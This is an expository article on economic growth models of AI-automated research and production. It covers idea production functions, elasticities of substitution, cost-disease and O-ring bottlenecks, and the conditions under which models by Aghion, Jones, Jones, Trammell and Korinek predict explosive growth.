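# Economic growth models of AI-driven research and the bottlenecks between ideas and deployment

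## How economists model ideas, growth and bottlenecks

Economic growth models of AI-driven research use mathematics to describe how output and incomes change when machines take over some or all of the work of finding new ideas. They belong to growth theory, a branch of economics that treats technical progress as a product of the time and money people spend on research. Aghion, Jones and Jones brought AI into that theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treating it as a further step in the long automation of tasks in laboratories as well as factories.

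Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. Cheaper research might raise that rate, but published estimates of how much vary widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which growth becomes explosive within six years. Both papers use the same few equations but differ on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much a slow input holds back the fast ones.

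### Growth accounting

An economy can produce more because it has more machines and buildings, because people work more hours, or because it gets more out of the same machines and hours. Growth accounting splits measured growth into those parts. Writing Y for output, K for capital and L for labour:

growth of Y = s_K × growth of K + s_L × growth of L + growth of TFP

The weights s_K and s_L are cost shares, the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They work as weights because firms in a competitive market pay each input what its last unit adds to output. If capital earns 35 percent of income, one percent more capital raises output by about 0.35 percent. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor, and economists use it to measure technical progress.

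In the official data that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income in US private business averaged 0.35 between 1950 and 2023, and labour's averaged 0.65. Suppose that in some year capital grew 4 percent, hours worked grew 1 percent and output grew 3.25 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.4 points of growth and labour for 0.65, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP. The growth rates of capital, hours and output are invented, but TFP growth did average 1.2 percent a year over the period. Rates vary widely by industry. TFP grew 1.7 percent a year in retail trade between 1987 and 2017, and 12.8 percent in computers and electronics.

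TFP is a residual, so any error in measuring what is subtracted from growth also affects TFP. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the ways this can happen. Attributing more of past growth to better schooling leaves less to TFP. So does attributing part of it to capital and workers moving out of badly run firms, which raises output without any new invention. Market power makes an input's earnings an unreliable measure of its contribution. TFP is still the best summary economists have, but two careful researchers can calculate different TFP series for the same country.

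### The idea production function

Growth accounting measures technical progress without explaining it. Most of the literature explains it by starting from the economist Paul Romer's observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which only has to be written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

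An idea production function turns this into an equation:

Ȧ = R^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity (TFP). The dot means the amount added per unit of time. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. When λ is below 1, they find less than twice as many because some of them pursue the same discovery. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes researchers more productive, as the microscope did for biologists. If φ is negative, earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries, and each new one takes more effort.

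Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

Ȧ/A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below one, the denominator rises as technology advances. Growth can hold steady only if the numerator rises just as fast, which requires λ × growth of R to equal (1−φ) × growth of A. Rearranged:

growth of A = r × growth of R, where r = λ/(1−φ)

Steady growth in technology requires steady growth in research effort. If effort stays constant, technology keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Suppose λ = 1 and φ = −2, which is close to estimates from US data, and TFP initially grows 1.2 percent a year. With a fixed number of researchers, that growth rate halves in about 28 years and falls to a quarter of its initial level after about 83. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on something outside it,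 which in most versions is population growth.

When φ = 1, the denominator becomes 1, so a constant number of researchers yields constant growth forever, and a country that doubles its researchers gets permanently faster growth. Romer's 1990 model had this property. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts it and proposed the semi-endogenous version instead. When φ is above 1, each discovery makes the next so much easier that growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers.

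Later models also use a second interpretation of the ratio r, the returns to research. A permanent one percent rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology r percent above where it would otherwise have been. If technology itself supplies the research effort, so that R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes Ȧ = A^(λ+φ), up to a constant. The growth rate then keeps rising whenever λ + φ exceeds one, which is the same condition as r greater than one.

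Population growth contributed only around 20 percent of US economic growth since 1950, according to Jones's accounting. More schooling, better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research supplied the rest. Those sources run out, since schooling cannot lengthen forever and the share of people in research cannot pass 100 percent, so a semi-endogenous model with no new kind of researcher tends to predict a slowdown.

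### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The team looked for fields where it could measure both research effort and the resulting growth over time. It estimated effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives an approximate head count. If φ were 1, growth and effort should rise and fall together.

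US research effort rose by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) stayed flat or declined, so each unit of research effort produced less growth. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s (Moore's law), but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and data on individual firms.

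The table gives the implied values when λ = 1. Its last column, computed from r, shows how much research effort must rise to keep progress from slowing while technology doubles.

| Field | 1−φ | r | Rise in effort per doubling of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6-fold |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | about 5 | 15 percent |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 64- to 128-fold |

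Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they also have by far the highest returns to research in the table. Research effort rose 18-fold, but that increase produced around twenty successive doublings. A separate estimate of returns for computing hardware is also high. *GATE*, a 2025 model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The 5.2 figure comes from earlier work by Tom Davidson on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

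Growth rates alone are enough to estimate r, but not λ and 1−φ separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recalculates the estimates for the US economy with λ at ¾ instead of 1. The estimate of 1−φ drops from 3.1 to 2.4, and r is almost unchanged at 0.31. The value of λ hardly matters for slow and steady growth, but it matters a good deal if research effort jumps suddenly, as it might with AI. Ten times as many researchers would immediately raise the growth rate tenfold if λ is 1, 5.6-fold if λ is ¾, and 2.5-fold if λ is 0.4, *GATE*'s central value before further adjustments. The eventual level of technology depends on r, but the speed of reaching it also depends on λ.

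*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a function in which growth rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers and past discoveries do not make new ones harder. Under that rule, a constant research staff would sustain constant growth, and a huge increase in staff would raise growth only a little. This rule is hard to distinguish from others using data from decades in which technology and research effort both rose smoothly.

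Erdil and colleagues criticize the evidence more bluntly. They call dividing output growth by input growth, as Bloom's team did, a "naive" method suited to rough estimates. A bigger problem is knowing which input to count. Progress in chess programs might depend on the few people who write the leading ones, on everybody who works on game-playing software, or on the computing power available for experiments. Erdil's team reports that in many data sets, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Bloom's team had the same problem and left out cases for which it could not build a credible series, such as the falling price of light, to which work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs contributed. Measurement error of this kind cannot easily explain the gap between 0.32 and 5, but it does make the second digit of either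 number unreliable.

### Complements, substitutes and the elasticity σ

So far research effort has been a single quantity. In practice it combines many inputs, such as people, computers, laboratory time and materials, and AI may multiply some of them without touching the others. Economists describe such combinations with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, CES for short. With two equally weighted tasks it reads:

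Y = [½ X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts done of each task, and Y is the output they produce together. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace the other. If the price of one task falls by one percent relative to the other, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. The tasks are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. Complements are like the sensors and steering of a car, where plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly one, but as σ approaches one, it approaches √(X₁X₂), a form economists call Cobb–Douglas.

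In this example, both tasks start at one unit, so output is also one. X₁ then rises a thousandfold while X₂ stays at one.

| σ | Output afterwards | Share of spending on the plentiful task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 32 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 266 | 97 percent |

At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ equals −1, and output is 1/(½ × 1/1000 + ½), just under 2. Raising X₁ a millionfold would bring output closer to 2 but never past it. At σ = 2, output has no ceiling, and the same thousandfold improvement raises it 266-fold. Only σ differs between the two cases, and no other parameter in this literature affects the results as much.

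Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis supporting an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, along with more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because when machines get cheaper, firms also shift whole tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The argument is good for the production of goods and services, but it gives much less guidance about tasks in a research laboratory, where nobody has comparable decades of data on prices and quantities.

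### What a free task is worth

Some arguments about AI concern a whole group of tasks that becomes so cheap that it is practically unlimited. With the CES function, we can calculate what that is worth from only σ and the group's cost share s, the fraction of total spending that goes to the group beforehand.

Raise both sides of the CES formula to the power (σ−1)/σ. On the right stands a sum with one term for each task. In a competitive market each term, divided by the total, equals that task's cost share. The tasks outside the group therefore make up a fraction 1−s of the sum. Now let the output of the group grow without limit. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power shrinks to nothing. Only the fraction 1−s remains. Undoing the power gives:

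output after / output before = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is above one, the exponent is positive, so the group's term grows without limit and so does output. If σ equals one, output is a product that includes the group raised to a positive power, so it has no ceiling either. Output is bounded only if σ is below one, when tasks are complements and the remaining tasks cap the total.

| Cost share s of the freed tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
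|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

The gains can be large even when tasks are complements. At σ = 0.8, if tasks that account for nine-tenths of costs became free, output would rise ten-thousandfold. A bottleneck argument therefore needs either a σ well below one or a modest cost share for the tasks that become free, and a writer who relies on one should say which.

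The formula also leaves the other tasks unchanged. In reality, the people and machines that did the freed tasks could move to the remaining ones. If they can all move with no loss of productivity, the exponent rises from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ), and the gain from freeing half of all tasks at σ = 0.5 rises from 2-fold to 4-fold. Which version applies depends on how easily displaced workers and machines can do different work.

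Computers account for about 3 percent of income in US private business, according to Jones and Tonetti. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free computing would raise output by about 3 percent with everything else fixed, or about 6 percent if all the resources used to provide it moved to other uses. Both estimates assume that the division of tasks between people and machines stays the same. If free computing led firms to automate tasks that people now perform, s and the gain would both be larger.

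### Cost disease and O-rings

The idea that slowly improving parts of an economy limit its overall growth came into growth economics from two sources. One is William Baumol's 1967 work on what economists now call the cost disease. Productivity in a car plant rises every year, while an hour of nursing still provides the same amount of care. Nurses could take other jobs, so hospitals must roughly match the wages that rising productivity lets manufacturers pay, and the same care becomes more expensive. People do not give up nursing to buy more cars, so the slow sector's share of spending gradually rises.

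This drift slows the whole economy, because aggregate productivity growth is an average weighted by spending. If one sector improves by 10 percent a year and another not at all, and each takes half of spending, the average is 5 percent. When the fast sector's share falls to a tenth, the average falls to 1 percent, even though neither sector's growth rate has changed. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The cost disease also appears in the σ = 0.5 row above, where the task that became plentiful ends up with a thousandth of spending.

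Computing seems to have followed this pattern. A chip today has some 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. Prices fell faster than use rose, as expected when σ is below one. This is only one case, however, and the share could have fallen for other reasons, such as firms renting computing as a service that statisticians count elsewhere.

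The other source is Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though the shuttle's other parts were working. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) borrows this illustration from Charles Jones. In Kremer's model, a product needs many tasks, each done well with some probability, and its expected value is proportional to all those probabilities multiplied together. If ten tasks each succeed 99 percent of the time, the product has a 90 percent chance of working. If one task's success rate drops to 50 percent, that chance falls to 46 percent, and perfecting the other nine raises it only to 50 percent.

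Multiplying task outputs together corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, at which a large enough gain in one task can offset a shortfall in another. The O-ring model is strict because no task's probability of success can exceed one, so improving the other tasks soon stops helping. Later writers applied this lesson to CES functions with σ below 1. They call the limiting tasks weak links, meaning tasks that are essential, hard to improve and complementary to the rest.

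### From hypothesis to adoption

A weak link can occur at any stage between an idea and its effect on the economy. Researchers form a hypothesis and test it, a firm turns the result into a product, and buyers adopt it and reorganize their work around it.

Judgment may be the scarce input at the start of the chain. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Testing needs laboratories, patients, telescopes or computing time, and some experiments last as long as the process under study. Products need factories and often a regulator's approval. Adoption needs training, new equipment and managers willing to take a risk. Deployment here means everything after the working idea.

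A stage between idea and deployment can limit progress because it handles too little or because it takes too long. If chemists design 100 promising materials a year and laboratories can test only ten, designing 1,000 would not increase the number tested, although choosing better candidates for those ten tests would still help. This is a CES function with σ close to zero, in which the smallest flow sets the output. Delays add up across stages, so if a material takes one year to design, four to test, three to turn into a product and twelve to spread through industry, instant design cuts the total from twenty years to nineteen. A fixed delay postpones any acceleration in growth and slows every feedback in which higher output pays for more research, but it does not lower the long-run growth rate, because ideas still arrive at the same pace.

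The basic equations leave out most of these bottlenecks. A limit within research belongs in R, which can itself be a CES combination of human and machine tasks, and a limit in producing goods belongs in the function for Y. The growing difficulty of discovery belongs in φ and would remain even if every research task ran at machine speed. Deployment has no symbol of its own because, in the simplest models, a new idea raises output as soon as someone has it.

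The omission also affects the measurements. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find, which would put the bottleneck after invention. TFP cannot distinguish between these explanations because it reflects an idea only once firms use it. The economy-wide figure of 0.32 may therefore combine the difficulty of discovery with the difficulty of deployment. If deployment accounts for much of it, AI that speeds up only discovery would face a limit that φ does not describe, and policies to ease adoption would be more valuable than the standard model implies. The figure for chips is less affected by this problem because it is based on transistor density in finished products rather than on how the rest of the economy used them.

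### One set of symbols

Authors in this field use the same letters for different things, so the sections that follow translate every model into these six.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between inputs or tasks; below one they are complements |
| φ | Effect of the existing stock of ideas on the finding of new ones |
| λ | Effect of research effort on new ideas at a given moment; below one when researchers duplicate work |
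| r | Returns to research, λ/(1−φ) |
| f | Automated share: the fraction of tasks that machines perform |
| s | Cost share: the fraction of spending that goes to an input or group of tasks |

β is the symbol that readers of the original papers will meet most often, and its meaning changes between papers with little warning. It stands for 1−φ in Jones's 2022 review and in the survey by Erdil and colleagues, but for the automated share f in the papers by Aghion and colleagues and by Jones and Tonetti. The 2022 review also uses σ for the strength of the effect of ideas on output, not for the elasticity of substitution. Aghion and colleagues write the CES function with ρ = (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so ρ is negative for complements.

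f and s are easy to confuse, and the mistake is substantive. A task counts towards f as soon as a machine performs it, but if σ is below one, its weight in s shrinks as the machine gets cheaper. An economy could therefore automate 90 percent of its tasks and still spend most of its money on the other 10 percent.

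## Aghion, Jones and Jones: automating production and research

In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines could come to perform almost every task in an economy while people still earned most of the income. The model appeared as a working paper in 2017 and as a book chapter in 2019. They see AI as a continuation of past automation, so their model has to fit a long period in which automation spread and growth stayed roughly steady. They first model the production of goods, then apply the model to research, and finally work out when growth would explode.

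### Zeira's model

The paper starts from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Output requires many tasks, which combine with an elasticity of substitution σ of one, the Cobb–Douglas case. One worker can do one unit of any task. Once engineers have automated a task, one unit of capital can do it instead. If all tasks matter equally and machines perform a fraction f of them, output is, up to a constant,

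Y = A K^f L^(1−f)

The automated share f is therefore also capital's share of income. If technology A grows at rate g and people invest a constant fraction of output, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−f). Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again. This effect gets stronger as machines take over more tasks. With g at 1.2 percent a year, growth is 1.8 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.4 percent when they do half and 3.6 percent when they do two-thirds.

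More automation should therefore have brought faster growth and a rising share of income for capital. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, but for most of the century neither US growth nor the capital share showed much of a trend. In 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed this stability among the basic facts of growth.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained the stability by arguing that people may invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep f constant. Aghion and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed and change σ instead.

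### Automation when tasks are complements

In their version σ is below one, so the scarcest tasks hold back output. Firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labour evenly over the rest. Each automated task gets K/f units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−f) units of labour:

Y = A [f (K/f)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f) (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, A = 1, ten units of capital and one unit of labour, suppose machines do half the tasks. Each automated task then gets 20 units of capital, each human task gets 2 units of labour, and output is 3.6. If machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, f rises to three-quarters, capital per automated task falls to 13.3, labour per human task doubles to 4, and output rises to 8.4. Output rises because human tasks were limiting it, and the same workers now have half as many of them to do.

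Collecting the terms in f gives a simpler form, in which F is an ordinary CES function of two inputs:

Y = A F(BK, CL), where B = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

As f rises, C rises and B falls, so automation has the same effect as making every worker more productive while shrinking the capital stock. If σ were above one, automation would instead make capital more productive. The expression for C also matches the gain from making a group of tasks free when the people who did them can move to the remaining tasks.

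Automating more tasks raises output only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. In the example, this condition stops holding when machines do ten-elevenths of the tasks. One more machine then adds as much output as one more worker, and further automation does not raise output until the economy accumulates more capital.

The split of income depends on a race between automation and capital accumulation:

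capital income / labour income = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Automation raises capital's share of income, but accumulating more capital lowers it through the cost disease, as automated goods get cheaper. In the example, raising f from a half to three-quarters lifts capital's share from 9 to 47 percent, and doubling the capital stock then reduces it to 31 percent.

The two forces can balance. If engineers automate a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks every year and no other technology improves, the human fraction 1−f shrinks at rate q, C grows at q/(1−σ), and the economy approaches steady growth at that rate. In the paper's simulation, C grows 2 percent a year and the automated share approaches 100 percent, but capital's share of income rises from zero to only about a third. One set of values that produces this result is σ = 0.5, q = 1 percent, investment of 21 percent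 of output and depreciation of 5 percent a year. With these values, machines do 95 percent of the tasks after 300 years, and workers still receive roughly two-thirds of income.

This outcome requires automation to be slow enough for investment to keep up. With the same numbers, if engineers automated more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital would become the scarce input and its share of income would approach 100 percent.

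### How well the model fits the past

The balanced case leaves out improvements to existing machines, which are a large part of technical progress. After replacing horses with tractors, for example, engineers built better tractors. When such improvements are included, growth, capital's share, or both tend to rise over time. In a second simulation, other technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share constant for 150 years, while growth accelerates throughout. To get closer to the historical record, Aghion and colleagues run a third simulation that alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none.

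Trammell (2023) reviewed Aghion and colleagues in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research. He calls the alternating simulation ad hoc, since fluctuations in automation will produce fluctuations in growth. He prefers the simpler version because capital's share has risen over the long run. In a standard model with fixed tasks, a share that rises while capital accumulates implies that capital and labour are substitutes, which goes against a good deal of direct evidence. Automation lets the share rise even though capital and labour are complements.

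The paper's industry data are less conclusive. Since about 2000, capital's share of income has risen in much of the US economy, including agriculture, construction and car making. If automation were the cause, the industries that bought the most robots should show the largest increases. Car makers bought more than 56 percent of the industrial robots installed in 2014, but across industries, robot purchases had little correlation with changes in capital's share between 2004 and 2014. Seth Benzell, the other reviewer of Aghion and colleagues, adds that what looks like income from capital may be profit from market power. The robot comparison is also a weak test, because in this model automation raises capital's share and the accumulation of machines lowers it. Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting measures past automation more directly.

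### Automating research

To isolate the effect on research, Aghion and colleagues let production use only ideas and labour, so Y = AL. They then put the task structure into the idea production function:

Ȧ = A^φ F(BK, CS)

S is the number of researchers, K is the capital they work with, and f, which appears in B and C, is now the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. Researchers do not duplicate each other's work here (λ = 1), so the returns to research r equal 1/(1−φ).

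Suppose AI raises f once and automation then stops. Capital per researcher keeps growing along with the economy, so the machine tasks become plentiful and the human tasks set the pace. F approaches C × S:

Ȧ ≈ C S A^φ

After the jump, C is constant. If φ is below one, long-run growth is still r times the growth in the number of researchers. Growth is faster during the catch-up and then returns to its old rate, leaving technology permanently above the path it would otherwise have followed. With σ = 0.5 and r = 1/3, moving from no automation to half of all research tasks quadruples C, and technology ends up 59 percent above that path.

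Either of two assumptions would turn this level effect into permanently faster growth. One is φ = 1, where any rise in research effort raises growth permanently. The other is σ = 1, because capital, which grows with the economy, then has a lasting effect on research. The growth gain from σ = 1 is small when ideas quickly get harder to find. With φ = −2 and a population growing 1 percent a year, automating half of research at σ = 1 raises idea growth from 0.33 to 0.40 percent a year.

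Continuing automation has a larger effect. If machines take over a fraction q of the remaining research tasks every year, C grows without end and

growth of A = r × [q/(1−σ) + growth of S]

Each year the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. If σ = 0.5, q = 1 percent, r = 1/3 and the number of researchers grows 1 percent a year, automation adds 2 percentage points to the growth of effective research, raising it from 1 to 3 percent a year. Idea growth then rises from 0.33 to 1 percent a year.

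That calculation assumes that machines remain plentiful, but with these numbers they do not. Effective human research grows 3 percent a year, while capital grows only as fast as output, at 2 percent (1 percent from ideas and 1 percent from population). Machines eventually become the scarce input, Ȧ approaches K A^φ, and idea growth settles at 0.5 percent a year instead of 1. Aghion and colleagues say in a footnote that the assumption holds if φ is positive, but r = 1/3 implies a φ of −2. Without better machines, 0.5 percent is the highest idea growth that any pace of automation can sustain in this example, and automating 0.25 percent of the remaining tasks each year is enough to reach it.

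The full 1 percent is possible if research machines also improve by at least 1 percent a year. Computers have improved far faster than that, but other laboratory equipment may not have. The paper also suggests that automation could replace population growth as the source of long-run growth, but with a constant population and r below one, idea growth fades unless research machines keep improving.

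Trammell objects to a different simplification. The paper sets q outside the model, even though the automation of research itself results from research. If discoveries determined the pace of automation, growth could become explosive for some parameter values, but the paper does not examine this case.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

The paper defines two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is physically impossible, but Trammell points out that so is endless exponential growth. The labels are a useful guide to how sharply growth would accelerate before something outside the model stopped it.

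A Type I explosion follows if machines can do every task in production. Labour drops out and output becomes Y = AK. If people invest a fraction i of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth of Y = g + iA − δ

Here A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose A starts at one-third and grows 1.2 percent a year, with investment at 24 percent of output and depreciation at 5 percent of capital. Output then grows 4.2 percent a year at first. A doubles every 58 years, so annual output growth reaches 12.2 percent after 58 years and 28.2 percent after 116.

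Full automation of research can produce a Type II explosion even if production still needs workers. The idea production function becomes Ȧ = K A^φ. Capital rises with output, and output rises with A, so replacing K with A gives a simple version of the feedback:

Ȧ = A^(1+φ)

To find when A becomes infinite, divide both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrate over time from a starting level A₀:

A^(−φ) = A₀^(−φ) − φt

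If φ is positive, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(φ A₀^φ)

A^(−φ) can be zero only if A is infinite, so t* is the date of the explosion. Since A₀^φ is the initial growth rate of technology, t* = 1/(φA₀^φ). With initial growth of 2 percent and φ = 0.5, the explosion comes after 100 years. The table shows growth before then.

| Years from start | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
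|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 4% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 99 | 200% | 2% | 0.4% |

Halfway to the date of the explosion, the growth rate has only doubled, to a level that many countries have reached before. If φ is negative, growth slows even though machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues show that growth also explodes when φ is positive in the version of the model that treats capital as a separate variable.

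With λ = 1, φ is positive exactly when r is above one. The estimate of r for the whole US economy is 0.32, well below one, while the estimate for computer chips is about 5. Whether growth explodes or fades when only research is fully automated therefore depends on which kind of research matters. Davidson and colleagues derive the condition for several research sectors that feed into one another.

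### Automating both, in full or in part

The difficulty of finding ideas stops mattering for whether growth explodes if machines do all the tasks in both production and research. Trammell argues that this should have been the paper's headline, though the paper never quite states it. The reason is that machines can then multiply without help from people or from new ideas. Leaving out depreciation and constants, the two equations are K̇ = AK and Ȧ = K A^φ. Dividing the second by the first gives

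dA/dK = A^(φ−1)

so A^(2−φ) eventually rises in proportion to K. If φ is −2, A rises with the fourth root of K, and K̇ rises with K^1.25. An exponent above one leads to infinity at a finite date, as it did for Ȧ = A^(1+φ). Each idea takes more effort than the last, but the stock of machine researchers grows fast enough to supply it.

Even partial automation can produce a Type II explosion if σ equals one. Write f_Y for the automated share of production tasks and f_R for the automated share of research tasks. Growth explodes if

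1/(1−f_Y) × f_R/(1−φ) > 1

The left side describes one trip around a loop. If technology improves by one percent, output and capital eventually rise by 1/(1−f_Y) percent. If capital rises by one percent, technology eventually rises by f_R/(1−φ) percent. When the product is above one, a one percent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of more than one percent. In the original paper, the condition is σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ) > 1, where α and β are the automated shares f_Y and f_R, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, not the elasticity of substitution. The version above sets σ to one.

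With the US estimate of 3.1 for 1−φ, this condition is hard to meet. If machines did the same share of tasks in production and research, they would have to do more than 76 percent of each. If they did all research, they would still need to do 68 percent of production. If they did only a third of production, even fully automating research would not meet the condition.

The condition in this result is right, but its published proof contained a mistake. In a corrected copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones marks the last step as wrong and refers readers to a correct proof by Trammell and another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

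A larger weakness of the partial route is that it depends on σ = 1. If σ is below one, the tasks people still do eventually limit growth and prevent an explosion, whatever fraction of the work machines do. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of σ for production between 0.3 and 0.7. With σ in that range, an explosion requires machines that can do all the essential tasks, or at least take over the remaining ones fast enough that people never become the bottleneck.

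### Limits to automation, search and physical productivity

Aghion and colleagues give several reasons why an explosion might never come. One is that AI may never be able to do some essential task. Automation could still raise growth, but people would remain a limit on it.

The search for ideas might also get harder even with no people involved. The paper separates two reasons why ideas become harder to find, and AI affects them differently. One is what Benjamin Jones, one of the three authors, calls the burden of knowledge. He has argued that each generation of scientists must learn more before it can contribute. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature than a person might escape that burden. The other reason is the depletion of easy discoveries, which the paper compares to fishing out a pond. Better researchers would not replenish them. Past data combine both effects in a single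 φ, so the value for machine researchers could be higher than the estimates from human research, but we can't determine how much higher from those estimates.

Physical laws may limit some tasks even after machines take them over. Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of 1943, performed 500,000 operations a second. The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight reached 9 × 10^16 in 2016, about 180 billion times as many. But power plants have improved only modestly, because Carnot's theorem caps the fraction of heat any engine can turn into work. The cap is 66 percent for steam at 600°C and cooling water at 27°C, so no invention could double the output of a plant that already converts 40 percent at those temperatures. If σ is below one, such tasks eventually determine total output.

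The paper applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Suppose an AI improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks according to Ȧ = A^(1+ω), with ω above zero, so that its intelligence explodes. Because physical tasks are essential too, output explodes only if the AI can also keep raising productivity at those tasks without limit. If physical productivity has a maximum, output cannot explode, but it can keep growing if machines do the physical tasks, because the economy can build more machines, as in the Y = AK case with A held constant.

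Growth under such a maximum could still be fast. In the earlier Y = AK example, if A doubled and then stopped improving, output would keep growing 11 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues also cite computing as a warning, since enormous gains in speed have not accelerated economic growth. This supports their view that tasks are complementary, but evidence from automating one group of tasks cannot show what happens when machines can do them all. Jones wrote in 2026 that an acceleration is distinctly possible, though he expects weak links to slow it.

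### Business stealing

An appendix to the paper considers firms' incentives to do research. In Schumpeterian models, a firm invests in research to win a temporary monopoly, which ends when a rival invents something better. If AI brings the next invention sooner, each monopoly earns less, so firms have less reason to pay for research.

The appendix splits innovation into two stages. A new general technology arrives at a rate μ, which AI can raise, and human researchers must then turn it into a product. The winning firm earns monopoly profits until the next technology arrives and other researchers put it to use. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as μ goes to infinity, human research falls to zero and growth stops.

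Their equations support only a weaker conclusion, that business stealing offsets part of the gain from faster invention. A higher μ reduces the value of an innovation, and with it the number of researchers. But as μ goes to infinity, the condition for hiring researchers becomes identical to the one in the ordinary single-stage model that opens the appendix. If people do research in that model, they also do it here, and growth stays positive.

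The paper mentions two further qualifications. If machines can also perform the second stage, human researchers are no longer needed and growth can explode again. If raising μ costs money, firms will stop paying for it as human research declines, so μ would not go to infinity.

### Trammell and Korinek on full automation

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, restate much of this literature in common notation and examine what happens once capital can replace labour everywhere. In the original abstract, they wrote that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth by letting capital both copy and improve itself. In their September 2025 revision, they are more confident about automating production than about automating research alone.

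With research alone automated, they get the same limit as in the example above. If r is 1/3 and production still needs workers, long-run growth rises from one-third to one-half of the rate of population growth. Growth could be much faster during the transition. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software matched the brain's ability and efficiency. Their calculation uses an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. Research on that scale might produce the machines that automate production, in which case the long-run figure would never apply.

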